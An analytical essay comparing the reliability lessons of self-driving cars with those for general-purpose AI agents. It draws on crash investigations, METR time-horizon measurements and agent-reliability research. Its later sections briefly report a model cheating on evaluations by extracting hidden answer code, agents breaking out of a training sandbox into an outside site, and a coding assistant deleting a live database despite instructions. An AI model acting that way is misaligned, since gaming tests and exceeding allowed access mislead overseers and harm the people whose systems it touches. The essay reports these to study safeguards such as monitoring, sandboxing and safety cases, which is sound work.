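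Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese web company Baidu, gave the best-known version. "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars," he told a conference in March 2016, according to Fortune (2016). In a fuller version in Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*, Ng says AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but he sees no way to work productively on a problem that distant. He gave a technical reason in *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*: almost all the value of deep learning still came from training on examples people had labelled, and the supply of labelled data limited what it could do.

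The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, responded to Brooks in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015). MIRI praised him for dispelling myths about current AI, but complained that the public debate had become about people's feelings toward the word "AI" instead of what Bostrom claimed.

Another essay by Brooks, *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise And Danger* (2015), warned mainly against hype, but people who mistake performance for competence may also trust a machine too much. Etzioni described a similar experience in a 2016 interview with GeekWire, in which he also called existential risk from AI "way overblown" and joked that autonomous cars were not going to band together and take over the White House. When he test-drove a Tesla with its automated driving switched on, he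 kept his hands inches from the wheel, terrified, because he knew what AI software was like. Within minutes he was getting comfortable, but then the salesperson told him to take over because the display showed that the car had not detected a large barrier.

### Accidents without malice

Most of this debate was about whether machines would turn against people. In June 2016, 21 months before the Tempe crash, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) shifted attention to accidents, which it defined as cases where a designer had a task in mind but the resulting system "produced harmful and unexpected results". Amodei and colleagues thought researchers could discuss such accidents productively without invoking superintelligence.

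"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts five problems by their source. The designer may specify the wrong objective, so that the system causes side effects or games its reward. The objective may be right but impractical to check often. Or the objective may be right but the learning may go wrong, either because the system tries something dangerous while exploring or because conditions change after training, which the paper calls distributional shift. Its example of distributional shift is a fictional cleaning robot that uses harsh factory chemicals in an office, or tries to wash an office pet with soap because it has never encountered one before.

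"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed that a system facing new conditions should perform well most of the time and recognize when it is performing badly, so that it can act cautiously or ask for help. The paper emphasized the danger of failures that give no warning. Safety checks that rely on learned components can also fail this way, such as a check that uses the vision system to determine whether a route is clear. Uber's software later made a comparable mistake about Herzberg's path, although handwritten rules were partly responsible.

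One remedy they discuss is to give training examples different weights. If a situation *x* makes up a share *p*(*x*) of the training data and a share *q*(*x*) of what the system will meet in use, each example of it counts

*q*(*x*) / *p*(*x*)

times. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 training images show snow, but half of the images in a new city will. Each snowy image then counts 500 times, so ten images determine half the result, and any oddity in those ten has a huge effect. The method also assumes that the correct response to a given input is the same in both places, and engineers can't test this without labelled data from the new one.

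Amodei and colleagues expected the problem to grow as systems gained autonomy. A program that only makes recommendations can usually do only limited harm, whereas one with direct control may do harm that people can't correct. The paper's introduction mentions autonomous vehicles as an example of rapid progress in AI, not as a hazard.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) later compared three of the five problems with real deployments to find what the definitions had missed. The Tempe crash suggests that one omission was human oversight. Amodei and colleagues classified accidents by where the technical design went wrong, but the NTSB mostly blamed Herzberg's death on an inattentive operator and the company that failed to supervise her.

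### From delay to danger

Before Tempe, critics of self-driving cars cited edge cases mostly as a reason to expect delays. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of deep learning, said in a 2016 interview that the cars did very well in clear weather in Palo Alto but struggled with anything uncommon. A person who comes across a parade can reason that the road is full of people and decide to wait, but a car with little data on parades might not recognise the crowd as people.

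Brooks collected examples from his own neighbourhood in a 2017 essay, *Edge Cases For Self Driving Cars*. One morning he drove to the end of his one-way street in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where roadworks had closed the only street he could legally turn into. He could either stop or break the law, and he chose to drive the wrong way down a one-way street. A driverless car would also have to break the law, or sit there while other empty cars queued behind it. He concluded that fully driverless cars were much further off than the industry believed. In most of his examples, the cars cause a nuisance rather than put anyone in danger.

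In a 2021 *AI Magazine* article on the maturity of AI, Mary Cummings, an engineer who studies how people work with automated systems, treats brittleness as a deadly hazard. She compares a speech system that can't understand an Appalachian accent, which frustrates a caller, with a car that can't recognise an object, which can kill someone. She cites the Uber crash both as a death to which computer vision contributed and as a case in which an inattentive driver did not realise that the car still needed human judgement.

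Both times she mentions the crash, Cummings cites a New York Times graphic from 21 March 2018, three days after it happened. The NTSB's full report had since shown how much Uber's rules contributed, so she blames perception too much in the first mention. The second is closer to the NTSB's findings.

Cummings also blamed companies for deploying the technology too early. NASA rates new technology on a nine-level scale of readiness. At level 6 a prototype has worked in a relevant environment, and at level 7, in her reading, it has worked in a realistic one. She put driverless cars at level 6 because they had been demonstrated in states such as Arizona and California and still coped poorly with rain, snow and low sun. She concluded that AI should not run safety-critical systems without significant human oversight. Waymo's crash record since then makes her rule look too strict, at least for that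 company in the cities it has chosen, unless occasional advice from remote staff counts as significant oversight.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini, Schulman and Steinhardt, 2021) extended the argument from cars to AI in general. Schulman and Steinhardt had also worked on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The paper points out that even stop signs have a long tail of unusual cases. A sign may be tilted or partly hidden, and a car should ignore one that is printed on a shirt, fixed to an open gate or held upside down by a traffic officer. Huge datasets had not solved this, and the paper calls driving "only a preview" of the difficulty in environments more complex than a road.

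Hendrycks and colleagues give the Flash Crash of 2010 as an example of a larger failure. Automated trading systems overreacted to unusual market movements and to one another, and about a trillion dollars of stock value disappeared within minutes. The paper does not mention that prices recovered most of the loss the same afternoon. Hendrycks and colleagues also want AI to be more robust than people, because people handled the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19 badly. They warn, too, that a system can competently do the wrong thing, as when an assistant that knows how to pay for a flight books the wrong destination.

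*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) drew on both papers in its discussion of safety. It applied the idea of failure under unfamiliar conditions, earlier illustrated with a fictional cleaning robot, to general-purpose assistants.

Marcus returned to the subject in August 2023, days after California let Cruise and Waymo operate around the clock throughout San Francisco. In *Face it, self-driving cars still haven't earned their stripes*, he pointed to a car stuck in concrete and to ten more that stalled in a busy street after losing contact with remote staff. He expected the same trouble from "automated doctors, automated psychiatrists", home robots and all-purpose assistants. Less than two months later, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian. In the same article, Marcus conceded that snow and rain were less of a problem than in 2016. Engineers can therefore solve some edge cases,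 and his argument depends on new ones continuing to appear faster than companies can fix them.

### Cummings's five lessons

Cummings served as senior safety adviser to NHTSA, a job she accepted in late 2021. Her 2023 essay in IEEE Spectrum, *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, draws five lessons from driving for AI in general. She argues that language models predict the next word in the same way that driving software predicts the next steering input, and that neither understands the situation it is in. In her view, the difference is that a language model's mistake may only produce nonsense, while a car's can be fatal.

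Her first lesson is that automation moves human error from the road to the code. Supporters of self-driving cars often say that human drivers cause 94 percent of crashes, but NHTSA, the source of that figure, described the driver's error as only the last event in a chain of causes. Cummings lists four crashes that she attributes to faulty software:

- A Pony.ai car hit a sign in October 2021.
- A TuSimple truck hit a concrete barrier in April 2022.
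- A Cruise robotaxi stopped suddenly during a left turn in June 2022.
- Another Cruise robotaxi ran into the back of a bus in March 2023.

These cases show that coding errors can cause crashes. They can't show whether the software causes more crashes than the drivers it replaces.

The failures are also hard to predict. A car may behave differently on the same stretch of road as the angle of the sun changes, just as a language model may give a different answer if the user reorders the words of a prompt. Cummings's main evidence is phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for no obvious reason. By May 2022, NHTSA had received 758 complaints about it in two Tesla models, and a German newspaper later reported 1,500 complaints about braking in Teslas. We can't calculate a rate from these counts without knowing how many miles the cars drove. Cummings adds that self-driving cars have about twice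 as many rear-end collisions as human drivers. In Waymo's later figures, its cars have rear-end crashes with injuries about half as often as human drivers, which conflicts with her claim, at least for that kind of crash.

Cummings's third lesson is that estimating probabilities is no substitute for judgement under uncertainty. In the left-turn crash, the Cruise car predicted that an oncoming Prius would turn, although the Prius was going too fast to do so. The robotaxi braked in the middle of the junction and the Prius hit it, injuring passengers in both cars. Cummings calls braking there the worst possible decision. In her slides for a talk, *Deploying AI*, she quotes the defence that the car "chose the one with the least potential for a serious collision" out of two risky options. Both descriptions may be accurate, because the software could have chosen the option with the lowest estimated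 risk when the estimate was badly wrong and nothing in its calculation indicated the error. Cummings also mentions robotaxis that drove through active firefighting scenes and over fallen power lines.

A company must also maintain an AI system, because the world changes after training. Cummings uses the bus crash to illustrate "model drift", in which a model becomes less accurate as conditions change. Cruise's software estimated where the back of the bus would be from the length of an ordinary bus, but this bus was articulated. The software also rejected lidar data that showed the bus correctly. The example fits loosely, since San Francisco has run articulated buses for decades. It is better evidence of a poorly represented case and of a bad rule for choosing between sensors. But her general point is sound, because a company that moves its fleet to another city should expect buses its software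 wasn't trained on.

The last lesson concerns effects on the wider system. Stopping is usually the safest response for an uncertain car, but stopped cars can block streets for hours. One driver was trapped among 20 Cruise vehicles that had lost their connection to remote staff. Cummings warned that the public might reject the technology if a stopped car kept someone from reaching hospital in time. Stopped Waymos later delayed an ambulance during the San Francisco power cut.

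Cummings wanted regulators to set limits on where AI systems may operate, issue permits, and hire people who understand the technology. She opposed a ban and even a pause. Nearly all her evidence comes from vehicles, so the lessons apply to language models only as far as the two kinds of system fail in similar ways.

### Which writers cite Tempe?

| Text | What it takes from driving | Use of the Tempe crash |
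|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | An example of progress in AI | Written before it |
| Cummings, 2021 | Brittleness can kill | Cited twice |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021 | Large datasets don't remove the long tail | The passage on driving cites a Tesla presentation instead |
| Marcus, 2023 | Edge cases persist despite heavy investment | None |
| Cummings in IEEE Spectrum, 2023 | Five lessons for AI in general | None, but it opens with Joshua Brown's death |

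The Tempe crash was world news, so it presumably influenced how people thought about brittle AI even when they didn't cite it. But researchers had described the problem before the crash, and later writers relied at least as much on Tesla, Cruise and the general difficulty of driving.

### Does brittle mean harmless?

The reassuring argument holds only if people refuse to give unreliable systems the power to do harm. The Roomba that Brooks described had no such power. A 3.5-kilogram robot vacuum that bumps into someone's foot at 0.3 metres per second does no damage. Uber's Volvo, like the Roomba, lacked an adequate model of the person in front of it, but it weighed about 2,100 kilograms and was travelling at 39 mph, so it hit Herzberg with roughly two million times as much energy and killed her.

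The Tempe and Tesla crashes therefore refute the premise as a general rule. Companies gave brittle software control of heavy vehicles because it usually worked. But the crashes do not refute Brooks, Etzioni and Ng's main claim that machines would not turn malevolent any time soon. A car can kill someone without malice, so that claim was never evidence about whether ordinary machines are safe.

### Does brittle mean catastrophic?

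The opposite inference also needs extra premises. Hendrycks and colleagues describe risk as a hazard's prevalence multiplied by people's exposure to it and by the harm it does. Brittleness makes a hazard more common, but a catastrophe also requires large-scale exposure and a system with enough authority for its mistakes to do great damage.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an AI system, and each copy fails on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, about one copy fails each day, and ten or more fail on the same day only about once in 25,000 years. If every copy has the same weakness and the same event triggers it, all 1,000 fail together about once in three years. Both patterns average one failure a day, but a city could plan for the first far more easily.

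*Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers could justify the safety of advanced AI, starts from a problem that car companies also face. Far more cars are on the road than engineers can test thoroughly, and an AI system will meet far more inputs in use than in evaluation. Some rare combination of inputs might make it "go haywire". Because developers can't rule this out for every copy, the paper concentrates on fault tolerance, which means arranging systems so that if one fails, others contain the failure. Its analogy is a car with independent brakes on each wheel. The approach is weakest in assuming that failures are independent, since copies of one model share their training. The Waymos that queued for help during the power cut ran the same software and got stuck for the same reason.

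*Position* (2025), a paper that urges AI safety researchers to adopt an "antifragile" perspective, makes the stronger claim that catastrophic failures, which it calls black swans, are inevitable in complex AI systems. In its formal account, a system chooses its actions using a perceived model of the world, and the value of a plan is the reward it is expected to bring over time. A "robustness gap" exists when a plan that is close to the best in the perceived model has a very different value in reality. Uber's software perceived Herzberg as standing still or moving along the next lane, so driving on was a good plan in its model.

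Every complex system may well have such gaps, because no model of the world is complete, but the damage depends on what the system controls. Herzberg's death resulted from a large gap in a system that controlled one car. Amodei and colleagues imagined software that overloads a power grid because it confidently but wrongly concludes that a region needs more electricity. A similar mistake would then affect everyone in the region. Whether that can happen depends on how much authority people give the software and what backups they put in place.

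### Is superintelligence a distraction?

Some writers conclude that brittleness is the real risk and that fear of superintelligence distracts from it. In a 2023 essay, Cummings complains about "Chicken Littles" who claim that machines can already outsmart people. Ng did not share her concern about brittleness, but he thought that fears of killer AI were already leading policymakers to spend resources on "a phantom".

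The evidence that brittleness is dangerous is much better than the evidence for most claims about future AI, because it includes deaths and detailed investigations. But crashes caused by limited systems can't show whether more capable systems would be dangerous in other ways. The case against those other dangers relied on what AI could not do, and parts of it were soon out of date. In 2016 Etzioni pointed out that no entry in his institute's competition had scored above 60 percent on an eighth-grade science test. In 2019 the institute's own program, Aristo, scored above 90 percent on the multiple-choice questions from such a test, excluding those with diagrams.

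Work on one of the two concerns can also help with the other, because Amodei and colleagues chose problems that they could study in existing systems and expected to become more important as AI advanced. Cummings's complaint is stronger when applied to regulators. An agency with few technical staff has to choose what to investigate, and it has a strong reason to start with a fault that has already killed someone.

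### One part of a larger risk

Hendrycks and colleagues include brittleness in a wider account of catastrophic risk. Their four research areas are robustness, monitoring, alignment (giving systems goals that match human values) and the safety of the organisations and infrastructure around AI. They rated the importance of rare extreme events at two points out of three, and that of several alignment problems at three.

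This position fits the driving evidence best because it doesn't assume that brittle systems are harmless or that brittleness alone leads to disaster. Its weakness is that the driving failures were small compared with a catastrophe, and the financial losses in the Flash Crash mostly reversed within hours. The claim that driving is a "preview" of something worse is a prediction. Defenders can reply that catastrophes are rare by definition, so a short record without one is weak evidence of safety, just as ten million miles without a death is weak evidence about a fleet's death rate. This is correct, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is.

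### Will institutions cope?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a more hopeful conclusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with earlier technologies such as electricity, which spread gradually and which societies learned to manage. One of their examples is the self-driving car industry, where Uber gave up its self-driving division after Tempe, Cruise's robotaxi business ended after the dragging in San Francisco, and Waymo, with the stronger safety record, became the leader. On this view, regulation and the market punished unsafe companies, so competition did not produce a race to cut corners.

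The history supports them up to a point. Uber stopped road testing the day after one of its cars killed someone, and investigators published what had gone wrong. But three companies are a small sample, and both Uber's self-driving division and Cruise were also losing a lot of money. Tesla is a counterexample. It kept selling Autopilot after two very similar fatal crashes three years apart, and it now runs robotaxis.

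Hendrycks and colleagues object more generally that strong safety rules almost always follow a disaster. They cite the 737 MAX, which Boeing designed under pressure from a competitor. Two crashes within five months killed 346 people, even though aviation has far more experience with safety regulation than the AI industry does. Regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide only after the second crash.

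Narayanan and Kapoor's argument can still hold despite these objections if the early failures are small enough to learn from. In Tempe, one person died, the car had recorded its mistakes, and everyone knew which company was responsible. Institutions had good evidence and time to act on it before any company put thousands of driverless cars on the road. They would have much less evidence and time if an AI system's first serious failure happened in many places at once, or if nobody could tell which system had caused it.

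## Which of driving's reliability lessons apply to general-purpose AI?

Most of what driving has taught engineers about reliability applies to general-purpose AI, meaning models, such as large language models, that people use for many kinds of task. It also applies to the agents that companies build on these models. These agents carry out tasks over many steps by browsing the web, running software or changing files. But AI developers have only begun to adopt the safeguards that car companies use against rare failures.

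### Typical success is a poor guide to rare failure

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures how the models' success rate falls as tasks get longer. It pays skilled people to do software tasks, records how long they take, and gives the same tasks to AI agents. For each agent, it fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the time a person needs. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses a chosen success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives horizons for success rates of 50 and 80 percent.

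On METR's original tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80 percent horizon of only 27 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, has a 50 percent horizon of "at least 16 hours" and an 80 percent horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. The two models' figures aren't directly comparable because METR (2026) changed its tasks in between. METR also warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

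Much useful work needs a success rate well above 80 percent. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to estimate how long a task an agent can handle at higher rates. Ord, an Oxford philosopher, treated a task as a series of steps, any of which can end the attempt. He assumed that the agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of the task, counted in the time a person would take. If *h* is the 50 percent horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is then

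2^(−*t*/*h*)

and the longest task that the agent completes with probability *p* is

*t* = *h* × log₂(1/*p*)

For a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours, the formula gives horizons of about 5 hours 9 minutes at 80 percent, 14 minutes at 99 percent and 1.4 minutes at 99.9 percent.

The measured 80 percent horizons are shorter than the formula predicts. METR's figure for Mythos Preview is about two hours below the prediction, and the gap is wider if the model's true 50 percent horizon is more than 16 hours. For Opus 4.5, the formula predicts 93 minutes, and METR measured 27 minutes.

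Ord withdrew the assumption in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. An analysis by Gus Hamilton had convinced him that an agent's risk of failing is highest at the start of a task and falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's formula is equivalent to

2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*)

A *k* of 1 gives Ord's original model, and a smaller *k* means the risk falls over time. The estimates for AI models cluster around 0.6, while the estimate for people is 0.37. If a person and a model had the same 50 percent horizon, the person would therefore do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

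The table applies both formulas to a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours.

| Success rate | Constant risk | Falling risk (*k* = 0.6) | METR's figure for Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 h 9 min | 2 h 25 min | 3 h 6 min |
| 99% | 14 min | 50 seconds | Not measured |
| 99.9% | 1.4 min | 1 second | Not measured |

The last two rows are extrapolations. Ord notes that METR's type of curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99 percent horizon about 20 times as long. He calls 99 percent horizons "deeply uncertain".

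METR doesn't report time horizons at high success rates because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. The same arithmetic applies as in road testing. To show a success rate above 99 percent with 95 percent confidence, an agent needs about 300 independent attempts without a failure, and for 99.9 percent it needs about 3,000. A full METR evaluation has about 1,000 runs, six per task, spread over tasks of very different lengths. METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow about as fast as the 50 and 80 percent horizons. That is plausible, but their current length is still unknown.

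An AI agent's failures are also unevenly spread across tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50 percent horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, meaning that it was estimated to succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person that long. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Many of its failures therefore depend on the particular task, as a car's failures depend on the situation, and can't be predicted from the task's length alone.

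Even these figures probably overstate the models' abilities. METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, and agents do worse on messier work. Some models also cheat. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR (2026) had tested in the same setup. In one case, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts.

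METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one task, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The technology writer Ramez Naam uses OpenAI's data on its own research work in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, and finds that the 80 percent horizon on those real tasks grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's results had predicted.

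### What another nine costs

Engineers often count reliability in nines, with one nine for a system that works 90 percent of the time, two for 99 percent, and three for 99.9 percent. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, described progress as a "march of nines" in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said every nine takes the same amount of work. Around 2014, he had a perfect ride in an early Waymo and thought the technology was very close. During his later five years at Tesla, the team got through two or three nines.

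If Karpathy is right that each additional nine of reliability takes the same amount of work, then equal amounts of work prevent fewer and fewer failures. Over 1,000 tasks, going from 90% to 99% reliability prevents 90 failures, going from 99% to 99.9% prevents 9, and going from 99.9% to 99.99% prevents about 1. A demonstration can therefore look nearly finished when most of the work is still to come.

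Karpathy's rule exactly fits a long tail in which every kind of surprise is equally rare, as with Koopman's second imaginary car, for which every tenfold cut in failures takes about 230 billion miles of testing. But if some kinds are rarer than others, developers fix the common ones first, and each nine takes more testing than the last. In the command and control program that Littlewood and Strigini describe, testing time grew much faster than reliability. At that rate, a tenfold improvement would require about 60 times as much testing, so his rule may be too optimistic.

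METR's results allow a rough comparison between Tesla's progress and that of AI models. Newsroom America reports that the models' horizons have doubled about every four months. To cut an AI model's failure rate on a given short task by a factor of ten, its 50 percent horizon has to grow tenfold under Ord's first model, which would take about 13 months at that rate. If *k* is 0.6, it has to grow 46-fold, which would take about 22 months. Tesla's two or three nines in five years work out to 20 to 30 months per nine.

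By this estimate, AI models are gaining nines of reliability at a steady pace, at least as fast as Tesla did. But the estimate relies on curves that nobody has checked at high success rates, and on tasks that are tidier than real work. It also measures progress per year rather than per unit of effort, and AI companies have been spending more each year.

Patel raised the better objection that much of the decade spent on self-driving went into basic perception and common sense, which language models now have from the start. Adapting a model to a new job might then be more like moving a working robotaxi to another city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy replied that he wasn't sure how much of these abilities the models already have, because they still make many mistakes. He added that software engineering covers far more kinds of situations than driving.

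Patel's objection weakens the comparison at low levels of reliability, since a new model may start with one or two nines of reliability that Tesla had to work to reach. It weakens the comparison less at high levels, where the remaining failures are the ones that general knowledge did not prevent. The number of nines needed also depends on the task. Karpathy thinks that production software resembles driving, because one mistake can leak millions of people's personal data, but that casual programming does not.

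### Rare errors at large scale

People also use AI models far more often than they ride in robotaxis. If people use a model a billion times a week and one use in a million ends in a harmful error, the model makes 1,000 harmful errors a week, even though it avoids them 99.9999 percent of the time. If use grows tenfold, its developer has to raise that rate to 99.99999 percent to keep the weekly number of harmful errors from rising.

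A single use may also contain many chances to fail. If an agent makes one harmful error per million actions, and a task takes 1,000 actions, about one task in 1,000 will include such an error.

Testing before release is unlikely to reveal a failure that happens once in a million uses. An evaluation with 1,000 runs has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of including one. After release, evidence can build up much faster than it does for cars. Three million uses without a harmful error would show, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is below one in a million. A service with a billion weekly uses reaches that number in half an hour. But the developer would still have to know which uses ended in harm, which can be harder than it is for cars. A serious crash usually leads to a police report, while a wrong figure in a spreadsheet may go unnoticed for months.

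The total also leaves out how serious each error is. A thousand bad restaurant recommendations matter less than one deleted hospital database.

### The parts of reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, draw on aviation, nuclear power and car engineering to divide an agent's reliability into four parts:

- Consistency: whether the agent gets the same result, in the same way and at similar cost, when it repeats a task.
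- Robustness: whether it copes with reworded instructions, changed data formats and broken tools.
- Predictability: whether its stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety: how often it breaks rules, such as those that protect personal data, and how much harm that does.

Researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark, which involve web browsing and working with files, and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each model did every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers then reworded each instruction in five ways, made tools fail 20 percent of the time, and changed the format of the data. They also asked the agents to rate their confidence after finishing, and used an AI model to judge whether the agents had broken any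 rules.

The consistency score shows what accuracy leaves out. If an agent succeeds on a share *p* of its attempts at a task, its score for that task is

(2*p* − 1)²

An agent that succeeds four times out of five on every task scores 0.36 for consistency. An agent that always succeeds on four-fifths of the tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1. Both are 80 percent accurate, but users of the second agent can learn which tasks to do themselves.

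Accuracy rose substantially over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none on the general tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a problem. Most agents handled broken tools well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. A person would hardly notice the rewording, so this brittleness resembles that of a perception network that misses a stop sign with a patch on it.

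Agents built on recent models give confidence ratings that are closer to the share of tasks they get right, but on GAIA they have not become better at giving low ratings to their wrong answers. If an agent is right 80 percent of the time and always reports 80 percent confidence, its ratings are perfect on average but useless for deciding which answers to check. A robotaxi that calls for remote assistance also needs to recognise its own likely mistakes.

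Recent models also broke fewer rules, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. The most common were wrong charges and refunds. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score because averaging would hide an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1 percent. Koopman and Widen make the same objection to judging cars by an average. The separate safety score has a similar weakness because it is based on the share of tasks with a violation multiplied by the average severity. An agent with the most severe violations in 1 percent of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one with minor violations in 4 percent.

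The study is better evidence about everyday unreliability than about rare failures. Twenty-six tasks with five attempts each make 130 attempts, so even if every attempt succeeded, the true failure rate could still be about 2 percent. The researchers used only one agent design for each benchmark, and their AI judge may make mistakes. An agent also gets a higher overall score for taking the same steps every time, which matters to an auditor but not to every user. The tests need checking too, since earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, and the models' predictability scores rose when Rabanser and colleagues left those tasks out.

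Developers have begun to report consistency themselves. OpenAI says its GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 percent of the questions in a spreadsheet test correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). That could mean that the model always gets the same 62.5 percent of the questions right and always fails the rest, or that it has a 91 percent chance of getting any question right on each attempt, independent of the others. Users would need to check answers differently in each case, so the figure is most useful alongside the results for each question.

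### Why the threshold depends on the use

Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent needs to be more reliable the more it does without a person's approval. An agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it acts on its own. They think programmers widely adopted AI coding assistants despite the errors because a person reviews the code before it takes effect.

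How much harm a mistake does matters as much as how autonomous the system is. Suppose a model drafts letters, and a good draft saves 30 minutes while a bad one wastes 5 minutes before someone throws it away. The model saves time overall unless more than about 86 percent of its drafts are bad.

Now suppose a company lets an agent built on the same model delete old records from its database. Each successful run saves $50, but a run that wipes live data that can't be restored costs $1 million. The agent is worth using only if fewer than one run in 20,000 does this. If the company keeps backups and can restore the data for $500, the break-even point becomes one run in 11. The backups raise the tolerable failure rate by a factor of about 1,800, which is equivalent to more than three nines of reliability.

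This kind of failure has already happened. Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI assistant from Replit, a software company, that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. Knowing how often the assistant usually succeeded at programming tasks would have been little help in deciding whether to give it the ability to delete the database.

Breaking even is also only a minimum standard, because it doesn't account for who bears the loss or whether the company would survive it. Human approval can lower the risk, but people who supervise AI agents are as prone to complacency as safety drivers, so a reversible action is safer than an irreversible one that someone approved in a hurry.

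### Restricting and releasing AI models

Self-driving car companies confine their vehicles to an operational design domain, a specified set of conditions such as roads, speeds and weather, and expand it gradually. For general-purpose AI, the confinement is harder to copy than the gradual expansion, because nobody can list in similar terms everything that people will ask a chatbot. Developers can more easily restrict what a model is able to do, for example by letting an agent read files but not delete them.

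OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes such restrictions during training. The company now trains its most advanced models in sandboxes (closed computing environments) without live internet access. It strengthened the sandboxes after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a test in July 2026. OpenAI concluded that it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone. ODDs were never meant to handle a model that searches for a way out.

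Staged release has a closer equivalent in general-purpose AI. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. For its Astra models, it added a mandatory alignment test before wider internal use. It has also held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

These stages depend mainly on the developer's own judgement, as Uber's testing in Tempe did. Outside checks are brief. METR (2026) had 10 business days to test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release and used five tasks. It wanted to find out whether the model would greatly speed up AI research, and did not try to verify that Anthropic had met any particular safety threshold.

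OpenAI's leaders have also proposed requiring every developer to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models pass a set level of capability. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they left open how to enforce this. They would set the levels mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity could show when a model has become more capable, but it doesn't measure how often the model fails in a particular use, which a reliability threshold requires.

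### Learning from AI incidents

AI developers can learn from their models' failures as self-driving car engineers learn from crashes. OpenAI paused internal use of a model designed to work for long periods after incidents with it, then built new tests from the failures it had observed. OpenAI says versions that did better on these tests also behaved more safely in real use, which is encouraging, though this is the company's own account.

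Reporting to outsiders is less developed. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", but its definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so the loss of one company's database would probably not count. OpenAI (2026) has published a framework explaining how its practices fit this law and the EU's code of practice. In NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*, OpenAI says countries define and report AI incidents differently, which makes risks hard to compare. It proposes common severity levels and reporting thresholds.

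Common definitions would help, but calculating a failure rate from a list of AI incidents also requires the number of uses, as it does for complaints about phantom braking in Teslas. Investigators would also need detailed records, like those the NTSB had after the Tempe crash, because the person who reports a failure may not know what the AI agent did.

### Safety cases for AI models

A safety case suits general-purpose AI better than a single pass mark, because it has to specify the setting in which a system is safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers use safety cases to justify decisions about building and releasing models. Anthropic's *Safety Cases* (2024) offered only sketches of them and said that a complete one could run to hundreds of pages.

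In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

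The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the guidelines, which say that developers should avoid rewarding models that cheat and should track whether models recognise that they are being tested. Developers should also attack their own sandboxes to find weaknesses, and keep records of the agents' actions that nobody can alter. A live monitor should alert a person and pause a run before it causes harm.

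These precautions are sensible, and most would also produce evidence for a safety case. But a list of precautions isn't yet an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. UL 4600, the standard for driverless cars, also requires an independent assessment. When OpenAI said in November that it had introduced safety cases, it named as reviewers its own Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

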